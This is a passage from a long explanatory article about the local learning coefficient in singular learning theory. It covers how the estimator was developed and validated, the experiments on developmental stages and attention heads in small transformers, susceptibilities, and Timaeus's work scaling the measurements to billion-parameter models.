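Suppose a network has 1,000,000 training examples and a final loss of 2.0000, and the sampled settings have an average loss of 2.0005. The logarithm of 1,000,000 is about 13.8, so β is about 0.072 and nβ is about 72,400. Multiplying nβ by the 0.0005 rise in loss gives λ̂ ≈ 36, the value for a regular model with 72 parameters. An error of 0.0001 in the average would change the estimate by about 7. The person running the sampler therefore has to check that the loss has levelled off, because stopping too soon gives too low an estimate.

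### What the Melbourne group did first

The first version of the paper, by Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei, appeared in August 2023, about two months before Timaeus launched. Its title was then *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*. It already contained the local coefficient, the Gaussian restraint, the estimator and the use of SGLD. Lau published the code in his own repository. The acknowledgements list Wei's Australian Research Council award and a gift from Google as funding, and credit Jesse Hoogland and Zach Furman, both later at Timaeus, among others for comments.

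The experiments were small, using two-parameter models with known coefficients, 1,000 data points and ten repetitions of each test. One of these models has the landscape w₁²w₂⁴, up to a constant, so its true coefficient was 0.25. SGLD gave an average of 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and a more careful sampler gave 0.19. For two models with a true value of 0.50, SGLD gave 0.45 and 0.47. The estimates were too low, especially for the more degenerate landscapes, but they put the models in roughly the right order. Another toy model had two regions with coefficients of 0.50 and 0.25, and over 500 repetitions the estimator on average ranked them correctly.

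They also trained a network with 1.9 million parameters to recognize handwritten digits, 80 times with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and 80 times with entropy-SGD, a method designed to find minima with low local free energy. They expected entropy-SGD to produce lower LLCs, and the estimates were lower. The prediction could have failed, so this is evidence that the estimator responds to the geometry. It does not show that the estimates, which were around 1,000, were accurate, because nobody knew the true values and the estimates tended to rise when the sampler ran for longer.

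In October 2023, Hoogland and van Wingerden explained the estimator to alignment researchers and directed them to devinterp, Timaeus's software package. They warned users to expect negative and infinite estimates and a lot of tedious adjustment. They cared less about exact values than about whether the estimates ranked models correctly, and wrote that progress on this was "bottlenecked more on engineering than on theory." They also left questions for theorists, such as why the estimator often gives sensible results at points that are not minima. One of their immediate priorities was to check the program on networks whose true coefficients mathematicians could calculate.

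### A test against known values

Four months later, Furman of Timaeus and Lau of Melbourne reported that test as equal contributors. They thanked Murfet and Wei for advice, and Furman had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. They wrote that the first paper had shown the estimator to be correct only for toy models with two parameters. For larger networks, it had shown only that repeated runs agreed with each other.

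Furman and Lau used deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another and have none of the nonlinear steps of ordinary networks. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix can, but its loss landscape is complicated because many combinations of matrices have the same product. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had recently derived a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks, based on the widths of the layers and the rank of the product, which is the number of independent directions in its output. The formula gave Furman and Lau the correct coefficient for networks of almost any size.

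Furman and Lau generated random networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 parameters to about 100 million, and made synthetic data for each. Their estimates followed Aoyagi's values closely across the whole range. This was also true when they first trained a network and measured where training stopped, as one would have to with a real model.

Two further tests checked the estimator's shortcuts. On a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons, SGLD gave nearly the same estimates as a standard sampler that uses the whole dataset, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and was much faster on the large ones. In the other test, Furman and Lau rescaled adjacent layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same, as the theory requires. But they had to adjust the sampler by hand for each factor, which would be impossible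 in a network whose symmetries nobody had listed.

The result for deep linear networks is the best evidence that the program measures what the theorem describes, but it has limits. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the best settings, whereas Furman and Lau measured the coefficient at one of those settings, chosen at random. They expected the two values to be close but did not know whether they were. The test was also closer to calibration than to a blind prediction, because Furman and Lau retuned the sampler for each size class, using recommendations drawn from their experience with deep linear networks. They compared the test to experimental physics, where an instrument that works on known quantities is trusted more on unknown ones. No one had calculated the coefficient for any deep nonlinear network, so they could not tell whether the estimates were accurate for the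 networks people use in practice.

### The second version

The second version of *The Local Learning Coefficient*, from September 2024, combined the two lines of work.

| | First version, August 2023 | Furman and Lau, February 2024 | Second version, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Lau, Murfet, Wei | Furman, Lau | Lau, Furman, Wang, Murfet, Wei |
| Authors listing Timaeus | None | Furman | Furman, George Wang |
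| Largest network | 1.9 million parameters | 100 million parameters | 100 million parameters |
| Models with known values | Two parameters | Deep linear networks | Deep linear networks |
| Other networks | Digit recognition | Small ReLU networks | Digit and image recognition, a small language model, small ReLU networks |

On her page for *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2025), Wei describes the earlier version as "emphasising the mathematics." The new one put much of the theory in appendices and opened with experiments on ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network. Practitioners often use higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum to get better results on new data. Lau and colleagues found that these choices led to lower LLCs and higher accuracy on test images. They used one set of sampler settings for each group of runs and removed by hand the few cases where the estimate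 was negative or the sampler failed.

The language model was a transformer, the kind of network behind modern chatbots, with 3.3 million parameters. The experiment was meant only to check that the estimates were consistent, and they were across ten training runs. The authors set β to 1/log 100, where 100 was the number of examples in a training batch. In the theory, that number is the size of the dataset, and the models had trained on about five billion tokens (pieces of text).

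Their disclosure of computing resources suggests that a university department could have done all of this work. The estimated total is about 470 single-GPU hours, including 150 for the deep linear networks. A group with four GPUs, the median for published work on large models, would need about five days, plus some time to find good settings. Between 2023 and 2024, the estimator mostly needed people with time to test it.

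The university and nonprofit sides overlapped. Furman, one of the paper's two Timaeus authors, was also a doctoral student of Susan Wei, another of its authors. Wei called both Lau and Furman her doctoral students in *Séminaire exceptionnel (Susan WEI, jeudi 13 juin)*, the notice for a talk in Paris in June 2024. The paper passed peer review and appeared in the proceedings of a statistics and machine learning conference as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025), with the same five authors.

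## How experiments tested the theory and changed it

Watanabe's theorems describe how a Bayesian learner moves between solutions as data accumulates. To find out whether ordinary training does anything similar, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC repeatedly while two small transformers trained. They released the paper in February 2024 as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* and later retitled it *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Transactions on Machine Learning Research published it in 2025 with "and" in place of "drives" in the title. "And" suits the evidence better, because the study found that the LLC and the networks changed together but did not show that one caused the other.

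The study is an example of developmental interpretability, the approach Timaeus had used its first grant to explore, which follows how a network develops. Researchers who instead analyze a finished network usually need some idea of what to look for. Measuring the LLC doesn't require this, so it might reveal that something has changed before anyone knows what the change is.

### Dividing training into stages

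In 2023, Zhongtian Chen and four colleagues found sudden jumps from one solution to another in small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. The jumps occurred under both Bayesian inference and gradient descent, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly with them. Hoogland and colleagues expected slower changes in larger networks, with short pauses between them, so they looked for plateaus in the LLC curve and called the period between two plateaus a developmental stage.

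They saved copies of each network throughout training, ran the sampler on each copy, smoothed the resulting curve and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time. A boundary between stages is a point where the slope is zero or close to it. A program can do all of this once someone has chosen the spacing of the copies, the amount of smoothing and how close to zero the slope must be. A looser threshold gave several more candidate boundaries in one of the two networks, so the number of stages depends partly on these choices.

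The larger network was a language model with about 3 million parameters, trained to predict the next token in ordinary text. It had two layers of eight attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The smaller network, with about 50,000 parameters, solved artificial regression problems. Each problem consisted of pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, plus some noise. To predict the next output well, the network had to work out the rule from the earlier pairs. Using information in the prompt this way is called in-context learning.

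Both networks went through five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | LLC | What formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Rises | Knowledge of which token tends to follow which |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Rises | Common longer sequences; use of token positions |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Heads that look at the previous token |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Induction heads and in-context learning |
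| Language 5 | 17,000 to the end | Rises | No significant change found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Rises | The best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Rises | In-context learning |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Falls | Specialization to typical inputs |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | Falls | Further specialization |
| Regression 5 | 320,000 to the end | Rises | No significant change found |

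Hoogland and colleagues used different evidence for each stage. In the language model, they removed the information about each token's position in the text. The losses with and without this information were the same until the boundary between the first two stages, then began to diverge.

In its third and fourth stages, the language model developed a circuit that researchers at Anthropic had described in 2022. Suppose a text contains "Mur" followed by "fet". When "Mur" appears again, an induction head uses the token that followed it the first time to predict "fet". Induction heads rely on heads in the first layer that link each token to the one before it, and those first-layer heads formed first. Once the induction heads had formed, the model predicted the 500th token of a text much better than the 50th.

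The regression network began by predicting nearly zero for everything, the best guess possible without using the examples, and then learned to use them. In the third and fourth stages, it kept improving on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones. Many of the weights that rescale its internal signals also dropped to zero, first near the output and then in earlier layers.

The stages were fairly reproducible. In five training runs of the language model from different random starting points, the first four stages appeared every time, though the last one split further in three of the runs. The regression network went through the same five stages in all five runs. Hoogland and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss in the regression network, which revealed only one of the four boundaries between stages.

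As a test of the theory, however, the study is weakened by the fact that the researchers found the boundaries first and then searched for changes that coincided with them. Networks change in many ways during training, so a determined search will usually find a match. To their credit, the researchers reported finding nothing significant in the last stage of either network, and they called their results preliminary evidence. A stricter test would have fixed the list of changes, and the method for dating each one, before anyone saw the LLC curve.

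### Measuring one attention head at a time

An LLC for the whole network can show that something has changed but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) refined it by letting the sampler move only one head's weights while the rest of the network stayed fixed, or by calculating the loss on a different kind of text. Both refinements keep the definition based on volume.

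Wang and colleagues applied both refinements to the same type of two-layer language model. They estimated a curve for each of the 16 heads throughout training and grouped the curves by shape with a standard clustering algorithm. The groups matched the heads' functions, which the researchers had identified separately by studying the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, heads with high values had memorized many multigrams, common sequences of three or four tokens that need not be adjacent. Heads with low values followed simple rules such as induction or closing a bracket. This match with function was not guaranteed, because the definition concerns only the loss landscape.

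Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to have higher LLCs on computer code than on ordinary text, because code is very repetitive. They expected heads that had memorized multigrams uncommon in code to have lower LLCs on it. Both predictions were correct. Two induction heads with nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text also differed on code, where one had a much higher value. Wang and colleagues inferred that this head had specialized in the kinds of repetition found in code. To check, they disabled each head in turn and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. The examples for this head did contain more punctuation and syntax.

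This is better evidence than the stages, because the LLC indicated a difference in behaviour that a separate method then confirmed. The confirmation was partly subjective, though, because the researchers had to read the examples and judge how code-like they were.

The same tools unexpectedly led Wang and colleagues to a circuit that no one had previously identified. They suspected that, around the third stage, heads in the two layers began to work together on complex multigrams and lost some information about simple ones. To test this, they measured the heads on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can handle only simple multigrams. The multigram heads in the first layer were among those that lost the most, which was surprising because they still seemed to be predicting multigrams. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads had started passing information to the second layer.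 When they interfered with that path, one second-layer head became worse at closing nested brackets, and the effect appeared at about the time they had predicted. They named the group of heads a multigram circuit.

### A prediction about memorizing and generalizing

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tested the trade-off between loss and LLC more directly. They returned to the regression problems but drew the hidden rules from a fixed list. A network can solve such problems with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any linear rule, or it can memorize the list and work out which rule on it best fits the examples. For any finite list, memorizing gives a lower loss on the training problems, but it doesn't work for rules that aren't on the list.

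Earlier researchers had noticed that some networks first approach ridge regression and later switch to memorizing the list. Carroll and colleagues argued that the free energy formula could explain why. With a short list, memorizing should be simpler and more accurate, so training should lead directly to it. With a medium-length list, memorizing should be more accurate but more complex, so the network should approach ridge regression first and switch later, taking longer to switch when the list is longer. With a very long list, memorizing would improve accuracy so little that the network would still be using ridge regression when training stopped.

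They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on lists of up to 32,768 rules, and on an unlimited supply of new ones. Networks trained on up to 128 rules ended close to the memorizing solution, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. Two networks trained on lists of intermediate length ended between the two solutions. The detour through ridge regression was clear for lists of 16 to 128 rules. Performance on new rules peaked after 2,570 steps for the network trained on 16 rules and after 14,700 steps for the one trained on 128, then declined.

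All of this fits the explanation, but it hardly counts as a test because the detour was already known. The LLC measurements could have contradicted the theory, because the explanation requires memorizing to be the more complex solution for medium lists and the simpler one for short lists. Carroll and colleagues couldn't measure the LLC of an ideal algorithm, so they used fully trained networks as stand-ins. The estimated LLC of the memorizing networks rose with list length and passed that of ridge regression at around the length where the detour began.

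Two results did not fit the theory. The LLC of the memorizing networks stopped rising at 32 rules, possibly because those networks had memorized their lists only approximately. More seriously, a Bayesian learner with enough data should eventually leave ridge regression, however long the list is, but the networks with 362 or more rules showed no sign of doing so. Carroll and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why. They considered whether these networks were too small, had trained for too short a time or had lost the ability to change, and whether gradient descent really differs from Bayesian learning here.

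### Susceptibilities

Wang and colleagues had compared LLCs on two kinds of text. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, asked what happens when the training data shifts only very slightly. Suppose a fraction h of the data is replaced with legal documents or computer code. The posterior then moves a little, and so does the average of any quantity φ calculated from the parameters. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which that average changes:

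χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0, which equals −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here n and β are the same as in the LLC estimator, ⟨φ⟩ is the posterior average of φ, and ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The two expressions are equal because each parameter setting has a weight proportional to exp(−nβL). Differentiating with respect to h brings down a factor of −nβΔL, and the change in the total weight subtracts the product of the two averages. The samples used to estimate an LLC can therefore also be used to estimate a susceptibility, without retraining the network or sampling again on the mixed data.

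Baker and colleagues took φ to be the rise in loss when only one head's weights change. Suppose φ is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for three samples, and ΔL is 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for the same samples. The covariance is about 0.007, so the susceptibility is about −0.007. The average of φ is closely related to the head's refined LLC, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which that LLC changes with the data.

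The new data can also be a single token in its context. After subtracting each head's average, Baker and colleagues took a negative value to mean that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value to mean that it works against that prediction.

They calculated these values for every head in the small language model on 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in data. The main pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for all heads and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their endings.

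The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it perfectly separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. If the signs had been random, the chance of a perfect split in both layers would have been roughly one in 16,000. The same split appeared in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined. A third pattern corresponded less closely to the heads that match brackets.

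This is good evidence that susceptibilities pick up real structure, though the group already knew about the circuit. Finding an unknown circuit and then confirming it by other means would be more convincing. Baker and colleagues also warned that researchers do not understand well how the sampler's settings affect the estimates. A follow-up, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), applied the method to Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters. It mapped the susceptibilities of 780,000 tokens in context and found clusters for hundreds of patterns, including the starts of sentences, mathematical notation and code-like syntax.

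### Who did the work

The contribution statement in the paper by Hoogland and colleagues largely matches the expected division of labour, crediting the Timaeus authors with leading the coding and experiments. Jesse Hoogland and George Wang shared first authorship, and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts listed both Timaeus and Oxford as affiliations. Daniel Murfet, at Melbourne, had the original idea and coordinated the project. Susan Wei, whom the 2025 revision lists at Monash, advised on the assumptions. Liam Carroll, the remaining author, was independent.

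But Murfet and Wei were not the only authors who already knew the theory, since Carroll had written his master's thesis under Murfet. The statement is also brief, and the authors wrote it themselves. It does not show who first noticed that the LLC was falling or who thought of treating plateaus as boundaries, and these details would reveal more about integration than a list of tasks does.

For the later papers, the authors' affiliations give a rough idea of how the partnership changed:

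| Paper | First preprint | Authors listing Timaeus | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues | February 2024 | Hoogland, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts | Carroll (independent), Wei (Monash), Murfet (Melbourne) |
| Wang and colleagues | October 2024 | Wang, Hoogland, van Wingerden, Furman | Murfet (Melbourne) |
| Carroll and colleagues | January 2025 | Carroll, Hoogland | Farrugia-Roberts (Oxford), Murfet (Melbourne) |
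| Baker and colleagues | April 2025 | Baker, Wang, Hoogland, Murfet | None |

In the paper by Wang and colleagues, Murfet was the only author who listed a university, and the three equal first authors were all at Timaeus. By the susceptibilities paper, he too listed Timaeus. That paper's definitions, proofs and experiments all came from one organization, so affiliation no longer indicates who supplied the theory. Murfet and Hoogland are the only people who appear on all four papers. This gave the work continuity, but it also made the link between theory and experiment depend on very few people.

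### What came back to the theorists

The clearest surprise was that the LLC sometimes fell, in one stage of the language model and two of the regression network. In the usual account, a learner gives up simplicity for accuracy as data accumulates, so the LLC should rise. The two leading terms of the free energy formula can't explain the drops. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC has lower free energy from the start under those terms, so there is no reason to visit the more complex one first.

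The smaller terms could affect which solution has the lower free energy. Suppose two solutions have the same loss and LLCs of 30 and 20, but the simpler one has a constant term that is higher by 100, perhaps because the prior gives its neighbourhood little weight. The more complex solution then has the lower free energy until 10 log n exceeds 100, at about 22,000 examples. After that, the posterior moves to the simpler one and the LLC falls.

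The first version of the study allowed for this by describing two types of transition, one in which the loss falls and the LLC rises, and one in which the loss stays similar and the LLC falls. It suggested that in the second type the network might be compressing a method it had already learned. The collapse of the rescaling weights in the regression network supports that idea, but the study did not present it as conclusive evidence. The 2025 revision still left the falling LLC an open problem. In January of that year, Carroll and colleagues likewise wrote that their trade-off did not cover falls in complexity, though the smaller terms might.

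Experiments also changed the vocabulary. The paper on autoencoders and Carroll's thesis had both used "phase transition", but some of the changes that Hoogland and colleagues observed lasted for thousands of training steps. A phase transition in the mathematical sense can be slow, because it is rapid only with respect to some controlling quantity, which need not be time. Since most readers take the term to mean something sudden, they borrowed "developmental stage" from biology. The new term describes the observations better, though the mathematics is the same.

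The new definitions were a bigger change. The refined versions of the LLC could locate a change within the network, which the whole-network LLC could not do. Comparing heads on different kinds of text then led researchers to ask how a head responds to changes in the data, and susceptibilities give an exact formula for that response. Theory also influenced experiments. Around the time of the susceptibilities paper, Chen and Murfet published a mathematical account of patterns in sequences, which they called modes. Baker and colleagues used it to argue that a table of susceptibilities should break down into links between data and patterns and links between patterns and parts of the network, which gave them a reason to apply principal component analysis.

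The experiments tested the analogy between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. None of the results forced anyone to revise a theorem, and they could hardly have done so, because the theorems do not cover gradient descent. The analogy worked well for the complexity of memorizing and badly for the networks that never left ridge regression, but Carroll and colleagues could only describe the missing principle as "as-yet-unknown." Theory and experiment were closely linked when the group was deciding what to measure next, but much less so in explaining why gradient descent should resemble Bayesian learning at all.

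## What engineers and compute added, and how fast

Most of the Melbourne and Timaeus language experiments used models with about three million parameters. A model that small runs on one ordinary GPU, and a doctoral student can write the code to sample around it. To take the same measurements on models with billions of parameters, Timaeus needed shared software, ways to spread the calculation over several machines, and a sampler less sensitive to its settings.

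### Making the sampler work on large models

The shared software is devinterp, a package Timaeus published in its first months. Its documentation noted that an early version could not handle transformers unless the user wrote code to convert the model's inputs. Version 1.0.0 removed that requirement and, according to the release notes, added gradient accumulation, which processes a batch in smaller pieces when the whole batch doesn't fit in memory. A later version estimates susceptibilities as well as LLCs and stores the loss on every token, so researchers can calculate new quantities from old samples. Timaeus lists van Wingerden, Hoogland and George Wang, all from the nonprofit side, among the main contributors.

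Sampling takes more memory than training, according to Timaeus in its review of 2024. For example, the sampler has to keep a copy of the starting parameters to pull the current ones back towards them. Timaeus made this manageable with two standard techniques. Data parallelism puts a copy of the model on each of several GPUs and divides the examples among them. Model parallelism divides a single model among several GPUs. Researchers also usually run a few chains (independent runs of the sampler from the same starting point), which can run on different machines at the same time.

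Timaeus was more worried about the number of samples. A larger model has more directions to explore, and if the number of samples had to grow in proportion, large models would be impractical to measure. Timaeus reported that the number needed grew much more slowly, and that a few hundred samples from a handful of chains often gave consistent results. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) later gave the settings used for Pythia, a family of public language models. Each model had four chains, with 200 steps per chain for models below one billion parameters and 100 for larger ones. The largest model had nearly 500 times as many parameters as the smallest but used half as many steps. One estimate for it took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a GPU with 141 gigabytes of memory. Consistent results can still be wrong, because chains that all stop too early will give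 similar values that are too low.

The sampler also has settings that ordinary training lacks, such as the amount of noise and the strength of the pull towards the starting point. Testing every combination of five values for each of three settings would take 125 runs, or about 18 days on one GPU at 3.5 hours per run.

Timaeus made this search easier by borrowing from RMSProp, a common training method. The basic sampler uses one step size for every parameter, so a step small enough for the steepest direction hardly moves the parameters in flat ones. RMSProp keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and takes smaller steps where that average is large. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) divide a base step size by 0.1 plus the square root of this average. If a parameter's gradients are typically about 9.9, the divisor is about 10. If they are close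 to zero, the divisor is about 0.1 and the step is about 100 times larger. The sampler adjusts the noise to match. Timaeus adapted this method from a sampler that Chunyuan Li and three co-authors published in 2015.

Researchers still had to tune some settings by hand. Urdshals and colleagues used a base step size of 0.001 for the smallest Pythia model and 0.000003 for the largest. On the package's download page, Timaeus warned that LLC estimation was "more of an art than a science."

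A mathematics department would find this work hard to staff. It produces no theorems and little material for a thesis chapter. It also needs someone who already knows how to run a model across several GPUs, and someone to maintain the software after the student who wrote it graduates. The contribution statement by Urdshals and colleagues gives an idea of who did such work by October 2025. Edmund Lau, then at the UK AI Security Institute, developed the theory. Einar Urdshals of Timaeus programmed and ran the compression experiments with help from Hoogland, while van Wingerden ran the first searches for sampler settings and managed the infrastructure. Murfet led the project and contributed to both theory and analysis.

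### Promises and published results

Timaeus usually announced work on larger models well before it published any data:

| Date | Aim or announcement | Largest models with published data at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Analyze GPT-2 by the end of the year | LLC: 3 million (language), 100 million (linear networks) |
| Early 2025 | Techniques work on "billions of parameters"; tens of billions planned for 2025, possibly hundreds | LLC: unchanged |
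| July 2025 | Models of up to 7 billion studied; circuit discovery at that size likely by the end of the year | Susceptibilities: 3 million |
| October 2025 | None | LLC: 6.9 billion |
| January 2026 | Susceptibilities being scaled to 20 billion; engineers sought for work on about 100 billion | Susceptibilities: 14 million in detail, with checks up to 1.4 billion |
| September 2026 | None | Susceptibilities: 9 billion |

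Timaeus set the GPT-2 goal in its first progress report. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, so if the claim about billions of parameters was correct, Timaeus reached the intended size roughly on time. But Timaeus gave no measurements to support it, and outsiders could not check the claim until Urdshals and colleagues released their paper in October.

The plans for 2025 were less successful, at least in published work. On the *Embryology of AI* episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Murfet said the group had studied models of up to seven billion parameters. Hoogland said they had validated circuit discovery only in models with three million parameters, but he thought it "quite likely" to work at seven billion by the end of the year. The nearest published result came in January 2026, when *Towards Spectroscopy* reported that groups of tokens identified in the 14-million-parameter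 model held together in models of up to 1.4 billion. That is evidence that the patterns carry over, but it falls well short of circuit discovery at seven billion parameters. The figure of 20 billion comes from a Timaeus hiring notice describing current research, not a finished result.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) reviewed earlier work and gave upper limits of 6.9 billion parameters for Pythia models and nine billion for a reward model. Both measurements came from Murfet's collaborators.

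In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Urdshals and colleagues tested whether the LLC predicts how far a model can be compressed. They rounded every parameter to one of a limited set of values and looked for the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. In theory, a model with a higher LLC has a smaller region of good settings around it and so needs finer rounding. Over a large part of training, the number of values needed rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is encouraging, but both quantities increase during training, so they would be correlated even if the LLC had little to do with compression. The fits also left out some of the saved copies of the model.

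The engineers had made the LLC measurement work on larger models, but these models did not show the stages that had made the LLC interesting in small ones. For Pythia models above 70 million parameters, the LLC rose smoothly throughout the period studied. This left few plateaus to use as boundaries, so the method for dividing training into stages did not carry over. Murfet had said on the podcast that nobody expected hundreds of clear steps in large models, and that finding structure there would require looking more closely.

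The nine-billion-parameter case was closer to a practical use. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones, and these models tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. Wang and colleagues used susceptibilities to estimate how each of 74,508 training examples affected this bias. Each example is a pair of answers, one preferred to the other. They then calculated how to reweight the pairs to produce the change they wanted, and retrained the model with the new weights. They call the method patterning.

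Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hardest part of a standard benchmark, where the worse answer is longer or more elaborately formatted. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy part, where style and quality agree, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The gain is less impressive because the same benchmark supplied both the target and the main test. Accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on a second benchmark, which the researchers had also consulted when choosing the target. The weights worked about as well for a model with 27 billion parameters, but the researchers only retrained that model and did not measure its susceptibilities.

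The measurement took about 2,000 GPU-hours on B200s, more than four times the estimated total for all the experiments in the 2024 version of the LLC paper. A department with four such GPUs would have needed them for about three weeks. Moving the sampler was a small part of the work. With four chains, 100 samples per chain and 30 steps between samples, it took 12,000 steps on batches of 16, which processed about 192,000 training pairs. Calculating the loss on every training pair at each of the 400 samples took about 30 million evaluations. The formula behind them is only a covariance, but programming that many evaluations efficiently is a job for an engineer.

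### Was the work fast?

Among results published with data, the largest language model with an estimated LLC had three million parameters in February 2024 and 6.9 billion in October 2025, a tenfold increase about every six months. For susceptibilities, the largest model went from three million parameters in April 2025 to nine billion in September 2026, a tenfold increase about every five months. However, Timaeus didn't have to train the Pythia models, which other researchers had released in 2023 with copies saved throughout training. Once the sampler worked on one of them, moving to the next size mostly meant finding enough memory and the right settings.

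Progress was slower before the partnership. Ten years passed between Watanabe's proof of the result behind the estimator and the Melbourne group's first version of the estimator for neural networks. This comparison overstates how much the engineers sped up the work, because the Melbourne group first had to learn a difficult theory and decide what to measure, whereas the later work extended a program that already ran.

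Mathematicians elsewhere have continued without engineering partners, but with the different goal of finding exact coefficients, as Aoyagi did for deep linear networks, or proving limits on them. Working alone at the University of Osaka, Kurumadani (2026) derived an upper limit for networks with one hidden layer and a wide range of activation functions (the nonlinear step in each unit) in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*.

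Kurumadani explains the rule as a shopping trip. The budget is the number of input weights on the redundant hidden units, and the shopper wants at most as many items as those units have output weights. The prices are the powers of x in the activation function's power series. Take a network with one input, one output and three hidden units that use the swish function, x/(1 + e^(−x)). If the data contains nothing for the network to learn, all three units are redundant, so the shopper has a budget of three and wants at most three items. There is one item at each price, and the prices are 1, 2, 4 and so on, so the shopper can afford the first two. Half that number is 1, so the LLC is at most 1 at the point where all six weights are zero. A regular model with six parameters would have an LLC of 3.

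The limit matches the known coefficients for networks with one input, but it can be too high for networks with more. A network with six weights is tiny compared with Pythia, but this result is proven, and no estimate for a large language model is. Kurumadani mentions the LLC experiments as one reason to want such values, since they help researchers interpret and check the estimates. Theorists have moved to larger models more slowly, but model size is a poor measure of what they are trying to achieve.

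Ji, Wang and Sun offer a fairer comparison. All three are in the computer science department at the University of California, Los Angeles, and their paper has no Timaeus authors. They studied Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, at all 154 saved points in its training. They identified a circuit for matching brackets by disabling parts of the model, then measured the loss landscape around each of the model's 144 components. Changes in the landscape's curvature tracked changes in how much a component mattered, with a median correlation of 0.51 after statistical adjustment, although much of this was a trend shared by the whole model.

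So a university group can work at this scale without a partner nonprofit, though the Los Angeles group did so about a year after Urdshals and colleagues, on a smaller model, and with a published theory and estimator to build on. Two papers aren't enough to tell how much time engineers save, since the Los Angeles group may have started later. Ji and colleagues also checked whether the standard sampler stays close to the trained model, which Urdshals and colleagues had not settled. They found that with the usual restraint, the sampler moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times that weight's size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the region immediately around the trained model.

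Engineers can also increase the number of experiments. By mid-2026 Timaeus had 1,943 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them. Many of the recent ones were versions of Pythia with 14 million to one billion parameters. Names containing "ablate" and "boost" suggest that researchers had weakened or strengthened particular patterns in the training data. A student could train one such model alone, but training and tracking hundreds requires a system.

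### What else could explain the pace

Any of several factors could have shortened the work without a division of labor between a university and a nonprofit. By early 2025 Timaeus had far more money and staff than at its launch, and the UK AI Security Institute paid for the compression study. Newer GPUs had more memory, and coding tools improved for everyone. Timaeus also expected automation to begin speeding up both its theory and its experiments in 2025.

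The timing also weakens the case for the split. Murfet moved to Timaeus in early 2025, before either of the two largest measurements appeared. While he was at Melbourne, the partners' published language experiments used models of only about three million parameters. Timaeus says it solved the main sampling problems in 2024, so the partnership probably deserves some credit for the later results. But most of the published growth in model size came after Murfet, its lead theorist, had joined the nonprofit.

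The case for engineers is stronger than the case for dividing the work between a university and a nonprofit. Someone had to choose a step size for each parameter and make the package accept transformers, and more GPUs would not have replaced that work. Money mattered partly because it paid for people who could do it, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. A department with the same engineers and budget could probably have worked as quickly. The nonprofit's advantage was that it could hire them, which few mathematics departments can do.

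Peer review remained slow for several of the papers. The 2023 preprint on the LLC and the 2024 one on developmental stages were both formally published in 2025, although part of the first paper's delay went into expanding it. The susceptibilities paper of April 2025 appeared at a conference in 2026. The 2024 paper on attention heads was an exception. It came out as a preprint in October and was accepted at a leading conference for the following year.

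## Where practice runs ahead of proof

The language-model experiments depart from the assumptions of SLT's theorems in at least six ways:

| | What the theorems assume | What the experiments do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Bayesian updating | Gradient descent |
| Data | Independent examples | Predictions from overlapping stretches of text |
| Starting point | A local minimum of the population loss | Any saved copy of the network |
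| Region | A bounded neighbourhood | All parameter settings, with a Gaussian restraint |
| Inverse temperature | A fixed multiple of 1/log n | Whatever keeps the sampler stable |
| Averages | Exact | Estimates from a sampler with no proof of convergence |

The use of gradient descent weakens Hoogland and colleagues' explanation for developmental stages but not the measurement, because the LLC describes the loss landscape however the network was trained.

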